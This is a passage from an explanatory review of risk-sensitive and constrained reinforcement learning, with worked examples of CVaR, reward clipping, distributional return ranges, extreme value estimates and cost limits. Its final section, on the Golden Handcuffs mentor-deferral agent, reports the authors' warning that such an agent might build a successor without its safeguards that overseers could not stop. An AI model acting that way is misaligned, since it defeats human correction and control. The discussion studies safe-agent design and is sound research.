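More data also helps with estimating CVaR for a policy the agent already has. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) estimated CVaR from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples of a long-tailed distribution. The error fell as the number of samples increased, but they warn that extra samples may not improve the estimate of the distribution by much. Their algorithm keeps the costs of safety violations separate from ordinary costs and adds a penalty based on the violations' CVaR to a quantile method. In simulation, a wheeled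 robot trained this way reached its goal more often and collided less than robots trained with risk-neutral methods.

A new agent has a different problem, which researchers call blindness to success. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds in one episode out of ten. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, because the worst tenth of its episodes are all failures. The CVaR would still be 0 if the agent's success rate rose to 90%. An algorithm that learns only from the worst tenth discards the successes, so it doesn't reinforce the actions that led to them.

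Muni and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: scheduling the level of risk aversion during training and capping rewards. A schedule can start with α near 1, where every success counts, and lower it as the agent improves. Methods with a budget partly address the problem because they learn about all budgets together, including high ones that only a success can meet.

Another option is to maximize a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Any weight on the mean makes the beginner's successes count toward the objective, but too much makes the agent choose the risky action again. With losses cut off at −1, the risky action has a mean of 2.6 and a CVaR of −1, so the agent chooses the safe action only if CVaR gets more than 44% of the weight.

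### CVaR in continuing tasks

In a task that never ends, an owner may care less about the total return than about how bad the worst periods are. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies CVaR to the cost of a single step. The method minimizes the average of the worst fraction of these costs once the system has settled into its usual pattern.

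Of the two gaits from the previous section, the cautious one earns 4 on every step, and the fast one earns 5 but falls every 40 steps. If each fall subtracts 10 from the reward, the fast gait has the higher average reward. But falls make up 2.5% of its steps, which is a quarter of the worst 10%. At α = 0.1, its long-run CVaR is therefore 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 5 = 2.5, so the cautious gait is better by this measure, with a CVaR of 4.

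The fast gait now loses whenever the reset cost is above 4, compared with 40 under the average. As long as falls are rarer than α and all other steps earn the same reward, the objective has the same effect as dividing the reset cost by α, which here raises it from 10 to 100. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, the same increase almost eliminated the SAC humanoid's falls.

The learning algorithm keeps three estimates and updates all of them from one continuous run:

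1. A threshold that separates the worst steps from the rest. For the worst tenth, it moves up by 0.9 units when a cost exceeds it and down by 0.1 units otherwise.
2. The value of each action, in which the part of a cost above the threshold counts 1/α times.
3. The policy, which moves a little way toward the action that currently looks best.

The policy has to change slowly because the threshold depends on it. If the robot suddenly switched gaits, its old threshold would no longer mark the worst tenth of its costs, and its estimates of the actions would be wrong until the threshold adjusted.

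In tests on replacing machines and storing energy, the algorithm on average came closer to the best CVaR than RED, an earlier method, and its preferred actions changed less often. The theory covers small tasks with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees only a locally optimal policy, and only if learning comes near enough to that policy late enough in training.

The objective also ignores the timing of penalties. A wreck that blocks a warehouse aisle for 20 consecutive steps counts the same as 20 one-step blockages spread over a year. The owner might find the long blockage much worse if it makes the warehouse miss the day's deliveries. CVaR of the total return over a day would distinguish the two cases, but the agent would need a budget again.

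## What a risk-sensitive agent cannot see, and ways to restore the loss

In the previous section, a CVaR agent still refused the gamble when losses were capped at −1, because −1 is worse than the safe reward of 1. This kind of caution works only if the agent receives a lower reward for the bad outcome than for the alternative. If the cap makes the two rewards equal, changing the objective doesn't restore the difference.

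### Two choices that caution can't fix

Suppose two gambles each pay 3 nine times out of ten. When they fail, the first loses 2 and the second loses 1,000, so their true means are 2.5 and −97.3. If losses are clipped at −1, both gambles pay either 3 or −1 with the same probabilities. They then have the same mean, variance and CVaR at every α, and they score equally on any other objective computed from the clipped rewards.

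If the alternative is a safe action worth 1, an owner who judges gambles by their average outcome wants the agent to take the first and refuse the second. A risk-neutral agent takes both, a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 refuses both, and no level of caution makes an agent choose correctly in both cases.

In a second example, the safe action always gives a reward of −1, while a gamble gives 1 or −100 with equal probability. The gamble's true mean is −49.5. After clipping, it gives 1 or −1, so it is never worse than the safe action and is better half the time.

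| Objective, with losses cut at −1 | Certain loss of 1 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | 0 | gamble |
| Entropic, β = 2 | −1 | −0.66 | gamble |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | −1 | −0.25 | gamble |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −1 | −1 | tie |
| Mean minus twice the variance | −1 | −2 | certain loss |

No objective that respects the rule "more is better" can prefer the certain loss here. The objective in the last row breaks that rule because it penalizes variance, and the chance of winning 1 adds variance. An agent with that objective makes the right choice by luck, since it would also turn down the gamble if the worst real outcome were −1 and gambling could not turn out worse than the certain loss.

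The robot stuck against a wall in an earlier example faced the same kind of choice, because its careful option had already reached the floor.

A risk-sensitive objective changes how much weight each recorded outcome gets, but no choice of weights can separate different losses that clipping or a termination floor has already recorded as the same value. The agent's camera may well show a burning warehouse in one case and a dented box in another, but if both produce the same recorded reward, the agent can't learn from its rewards that the fire is worse.

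### The lowest return a distributional agent can represent

A learning algorithm can impose a floor on returns even when rewards are not clipped. C51, introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), represents returns in Atari games with 51 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10. To build a target, the algorithm multiplies each value by γ and adds the latest reward. Any result below −10 becomes −10, and any result above 10 becomes 10. If a result falls between two of the 51 values, the algorithm splits its probability between them.

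A gamble yields 3 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise. C51 records the loss as −10, so it values the gamble at 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 and prefers it to a safe reward of 1. The true mean is −7.3. A CVaR agent built on the same distribution would refuse the gamble, but it could not distinguish a loss of 100 from a loss of 10,000.

The range is narrow even for clipped rewards, which allow returns as low as −100 at γ = 0.99. The range comes from the paper's preliminary experiments on five games, where it worked well.

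*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends packing the allowed returns densely around the true range and predicts significantly better performance as a result. This is sensible if the engineer knows the true range, but an engineer who has never seen a disaster will probably leave its return out of the range. Moving outlying targets to the ends of a fixed range is still current practice. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it, and so does the method for learning from recorded data in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026).

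Widening the range can make a safe action look risky. If 51 evenly spaced returns cover −1,000 to 10, they are 20.2 apart, and the top two are −10.2 and 10. A guaranteed reward of 1 falls between them, so the algorithm records it as a 45% chance of −10.2 and a 55% chance of 10. The mean is still 1, but CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 1 to −10.2.

*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) lets the agent learn the range during training. It uses a related method that also assigns probabilities to a fixed set of bins, but only to estimate the mean. The algorithm penalizes a wide range but pushes the ends outwards when too much of the targets' probability falls outside. On 11 simulated control tasks, it roughly matched a fixed range of −100 to 100 in most cases and did better on several, especially those with a humanoid.

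Those tests don't show whether the range would widen to include a rare disaster. One disaster in 10,000 samples adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average share of probability outside the range, so the penalty on width might keep the range from widening. The learned ranges also came out almost symmetric around zero, which is a poor fit for a task with huge losses and small gains. Quantile methods don't need a range, but Chang and colleagues point out that the most extreme quantiles are hard to estimate.

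### Estimating losses too rare to sample

Suppose an agent has 2,000 recorded runs and its owner cares about the worst 0.1% of runs. Only two runs are that bad, too few for their average to be a reliable estimate. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used by insurers and flood engineers, can also use the bad but less extreme runs to make the estimate.

The method picks a threshold u and looks at how far the losses above it exceed it. For many distributions, these excesses roughly follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution once u is high enough. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If the excesses have mean m and variance v, a simple fit is

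ξ = (v − m²)/(2v) and σ = m(v + m²)/(2v).

The average of the worst losses is then approximately

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the number of times more common it is to exceed the threshold than to be among the worst losses.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs (5%) lose more than 20, and their losses exceed 20 by an average of 10. For the worst one in a thousand runs, s is 50. If the standard deviation of the excesses is also 10, ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ(1 + log s), and the estimate is about 69. If it is 14.1, ξ is 0.25 and the estimate rises to about 96.

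This method depends on losses being recorded in full. If losses had been capped at 30, and the excesses were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the fitted curve would end at exactly 30, implying that no larger loss was possible.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) used such estimates to train policies. Its algorithm had to recalculate the estimate once for every parameter to determine which way to adjust the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, compute all the adjustments together. If a statistical test finds no threshold above which the curve fits, their algorithm goes back to averaging the worst recorded losses.

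The paper's main test is a trading problem in which the agent has to cover what it will owe on an option, and the price of the underlying asset occasionally jumps upwards. The test compares two identical networks trained to reduce the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one with the extrapolated estimate and one with the plain average.

On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two policies performed almost identically. Both had a mean error of −1.31 (positive errors are losses), and their largest losses were 48.80 with extrapolation and 50.09 without. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then generated 3,000 paths on which the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%. On these paths, the mean loss was 10.03 with extrapolation and 17.49 without, and the largest losses were 84.36 and 114.27.

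Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that overall risk did not necessarily fall by the same amount, since the second test consists only of extreme cases. The advantage persisted when they cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. But the paths in every test came from the same simulator as the training data, so no test included a new kind of disaster.

The method assumes that the worst losses follow the same pattern as less severe ones. Records of dropped parcels may help estimate the losses on the worst day of dropped parcels, but they can't be used to estimate the losses from a warehouse fire.

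### Harm as a separate cost with a limit

An engineer can restore the loss more directly by recording harm separately from reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives both a reward and a cost at each step. It must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. The engineer can still clip the reward to stabilize learning, as long as the cost is not clipped.

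A limit of 1 then gives the right result in both examples from the start of this section. The gambles that lose 2 and 1,000 one time in ten have expected costs of 0.2 and 100, so the limit allows the first and rules out the second. In the other example, the certain loss has an expected cost of 1, which the limit just allows, and the gamble has an expected cost of 50, which it rules out.

Most algorithms enforce the limit with a multiplier, written λ. The agent maximizes

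expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

and λ moves after each batch of experience. It rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never below zero.

Suppose a risky action earns 3 nine times out of ten, and otherwise earns nothing and causes 100 units of harm. Its expected reward is 2.7 and its expected cost is 10. The safe action earns 1 and causes no harm, and the limit is 1. The agent prefers the risky action when 2.7 − 10λ > 1, or λ < 0.17.

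If λ starts at 0 and moves by 0.01 times the excess cost, it rises by 0.09 after each batch of risky actions. After two batches it is 0.18, and the agent switches to the safe action. From then on λ hovers around 0.17, where the harm of 100 reduces the agent's reward by 17. This is the threshold g/p from the section on capped penalties, with g = 1.7 and p = 0.1, but the engineer didn't have to know either number.

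With a limit, the designer can also specify a small amount of risk, which was not possible with a fixed penalty in the examples of Massiani and colleagues. The best policy here takes the risky action 10% of the time, for an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 1.17. The agent switches back and forth during training, so the 10% is an average over many batches, and the final policy may be at either extreme.

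The engineer still has to choose the limit, and a limit on average harm permits some actions that carry a small chance of disaster. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 900 units of harm has an expected harm of 0.9, so a limit of 1 allows it every time.

### A cap on the multiplier

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) warns that a large Lagrange multiplier λ can destabilize learning by forcing the policy to change too abruptly, which gives engineers a reason to limit how large λ grows.

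But suppose the engineer caps λ at 0.1 in the example above. The risky action then scores 2.7 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.7, ignoring the limit term that both actions share, and the safe one scores 1, so the agent always takes the risky action. Its average cost stays at ten times the limit, λ stays at its cap, and a harm of 100 never lowers the agent's score by more than 10.

So the cap brings back a floor, though a milder one than clipping. If the cost is recorded in full, a harm of 1,000 still counts ten times as much as a harm of 100, and the agent can tell the two gambles apart. If every accident is recorded as a cost of 1, whatever the damage, the cap is a capped penalty and has to exceed g/p like any other.

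An agent may hit the cap often. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an algorithm holds the policy fixed and solves exactly for the best multiplier λ between zero and the cap, λ jumps from one end of that range to the other as the average cost crosses the limit. Adding a term that grows with the square of λ makes the rise gradual. However, the penalty is then zero until the cost exceeds the limit, so an agent that needs a penalty to restrain it would settle slightly above the limit.

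A multiplier stuck at its cap is a reason to check whether the constraint is impossible to meet or the cap is too low. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning the movements of self-driving cars, learns a separate multiplier for each state. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. The method treats any value above a set threshold as infinite.

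Enwerem and colleagues instead give the CVaR of safety costs a fixed weight. This avoids an unstable multiplier, but the engineer must find a large enough weight by hand.

### Limits on the worst costs

An engineer can account for rare disasters by limiting the CVaR of the cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, test this first in a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always has a cost of 4. The short one has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard happens to be there. The limit on the CVaR is 5.

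With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, so a limit on the average cost allows it. The worst 5% of runs on that route all have a cost of 20, so a limit on those runs rules it out. An agent with a limit on the average cost took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC, an existing algorithm that limits the CVaR, found the long route in six runs. When the chance of a guard was only 10%, it found the long route in three.

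WCSAC's failures came from too much caution during learning. The agent overestimated the cost of the long route, explored too little, and could end up taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, ORAC, trains several networks and uses their disagreement to explore places where the reward might be higher or the cost lower than the average estimate. It found the long route in ten runs out of ten with the more common guard and eight out of ten with the rarer one. (The maze also had a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long route.)

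The CVaR limit still allows some rare disasters. If the guard appeared less than about once in 120 runs, the worst 5% of short trips would cost less than 5 on average, so the limit would allow the short route. But a worse disaster must be rarer to be allowed. If meeting the guard cost 2,000, the limit would allow the short route only if the guard appeared less than about once in 13,000 runs. With costs capped at 20, the threshold would stay at about one in 120 however bad the real harm was.

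McCarthy and colleagues then used three larger simulations. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a robot has to reach targets among obstacles. In CityLearn, the agent heats and cools a building through random power cuts. The two risk-averse agents had to keep the average cost of their worst runs below the limit. The last column gives this average, taken over the worst half of runs for the two robot tasks and the worst 5% for CityLearn.

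| Task and cost limit | Agent | Reward | Mean cost | Worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | average limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1, 10 | average limit | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| CityLearn, 720 | average limit | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| | WCSAC | −1,417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
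| | ORAC | −1,299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

In the robot tasks, the risk-averse agents cut the cost of the worst runs by more than half and lost little reward. In CityLearn, they lost a lot of reward. The agent with a limit on average cost broke that limit in all three tasks, so part of the improvement may come from correcting a method that wasn't working. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are mostly small compared with the variation between training runs.

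The robot tasks have their own floor, because hitting an obstacle, entering a hazard zone and pressing the wrong button all incur a cost of 1. The tasks therefore test whether an agent can have fewer accidents, but not whether it would avoid the worst ones. McCarthy and colleagues also do not guarantee safety during training, since the agent learns about costs by incurring them.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a cost limit with extreme value theory. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest costs and sets the limit on an extreme quantile, so the constraint doesn't depend only on the few worst runs in the data.

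### Golden Handcuffs

A separate cost works only if someone can measure the harm and the agent experiences some of it, at least in simulation. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that acts to avoid a large loss it has never received. The real environment gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent's prior (the probabilities it gives to possible environments before it has any data) also includes environments where rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses.

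After a long run of good rewards, the agent is confident that familiar behaviour is safe. A new plan can earn at most 1 per step and might lose L. The agent hands control to a mentor (a human operator or a trusted program) whenever the value it predicts for itself drops to −1 or below. This value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it always lies between −L and 1.

If L = 999 and the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − 1,000q, so a probability of only 0.2% is enough to bring it down to −1 or lower.

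This arrangement is the opposite of a floor, because the agent considers losses larger than any it will meet in training. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant that also reverses the termination floor. In this variant, the agent imagines only rewards between 0 and 1, but if the environment stops producing rewards, each missing one counts as −L instead of zero.

The first of their two main theorems is about performance. It assumes that the prior includes the real environment and that rewards are never negative. The agent must also let a randomly chosen mentor take over at random times. These takeovers become less likely to start but slowly get longer. The agent then eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. Among the first T steps, the number on which it does noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so these steps make up a shrinking share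 of the total.

The agent can rely on its mentors for a long time. At step t, it has a t^(−1/3) chance of starting a stretch under a mentor, and each stretch lasts log t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the chance at step one million is 1% and a stretch lasts about 230 steps, so mentors still choose about 70% of the actions. Their share falls to 10% only after some 50 billion steps. The agent also defers to a mentor whenever its predicted value is too low. The theorem bounds the expected number of these steps, but with L = 999 and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the real environment, the bound is about 6.9 million.

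The second theorem is about safety. Take any event that a computer program can recognize from the record of what the agent has done and observed. If the program is short enough for the chosen L, the agent's own reward-maximizing policy will never be the first to cause the event. Only a mentor can do that. The theorem needs a prior that covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

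1. Take any environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far.
2. The prior also contains a twin of it, which behaves identically until the event happens for the first time and then pays −L for ever.
3. The event hasn't happened yet, so no evidence counts against the twin. It keeps a share of the probability that depends on the length of the program describing the event.
4. If L is large enough, this share pulls the predicted value of causing the event to −1 or below. The reward-maximizing policy acts only when it can keep the value above −1, so it avoids the event.

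Each extra bit in the program halves the twin's share, so L has to double. An event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. Catastrophes that take a long program to define are therefore the hardest to cover.

The protection also weakens once a mentor has caused the event. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will not cause any of the first 36 occurrences. For anything the mentors do regularly, the agent goes back to maximizing the rewards it receives, including any floor the designer built into them.

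### What the Golden Handcuffs leave unsolved

No computer can run this agent, because its prior includes every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen say earlier work shows how to defend against events that a program can recognize quickly, but that the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They suggest neural networks may approximate this kind of prior well enough for existing training methods to imitate the agent. Nobody has tested that for this design, and the paper reports no experiments.

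The agent also avoids good surprises. It may never achieve a result that takes more skill than any mentor has, because the first success would be a new event. Increasing L makes it defer more often, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether a useful balance exists. An agent whose mentors had tried neither of the two gambles that lose 2 and 1,000 could easily refuse both, as the CVaR agent did.

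The mentors must also be safe. They have to know a safe action whenever they take over, which may be difficult if the agent or another mentor created the situation. Unlike the human overseer in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, they don't have to recognize every catastrophe.

Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent plans as though no mentor will ever interrupt it, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
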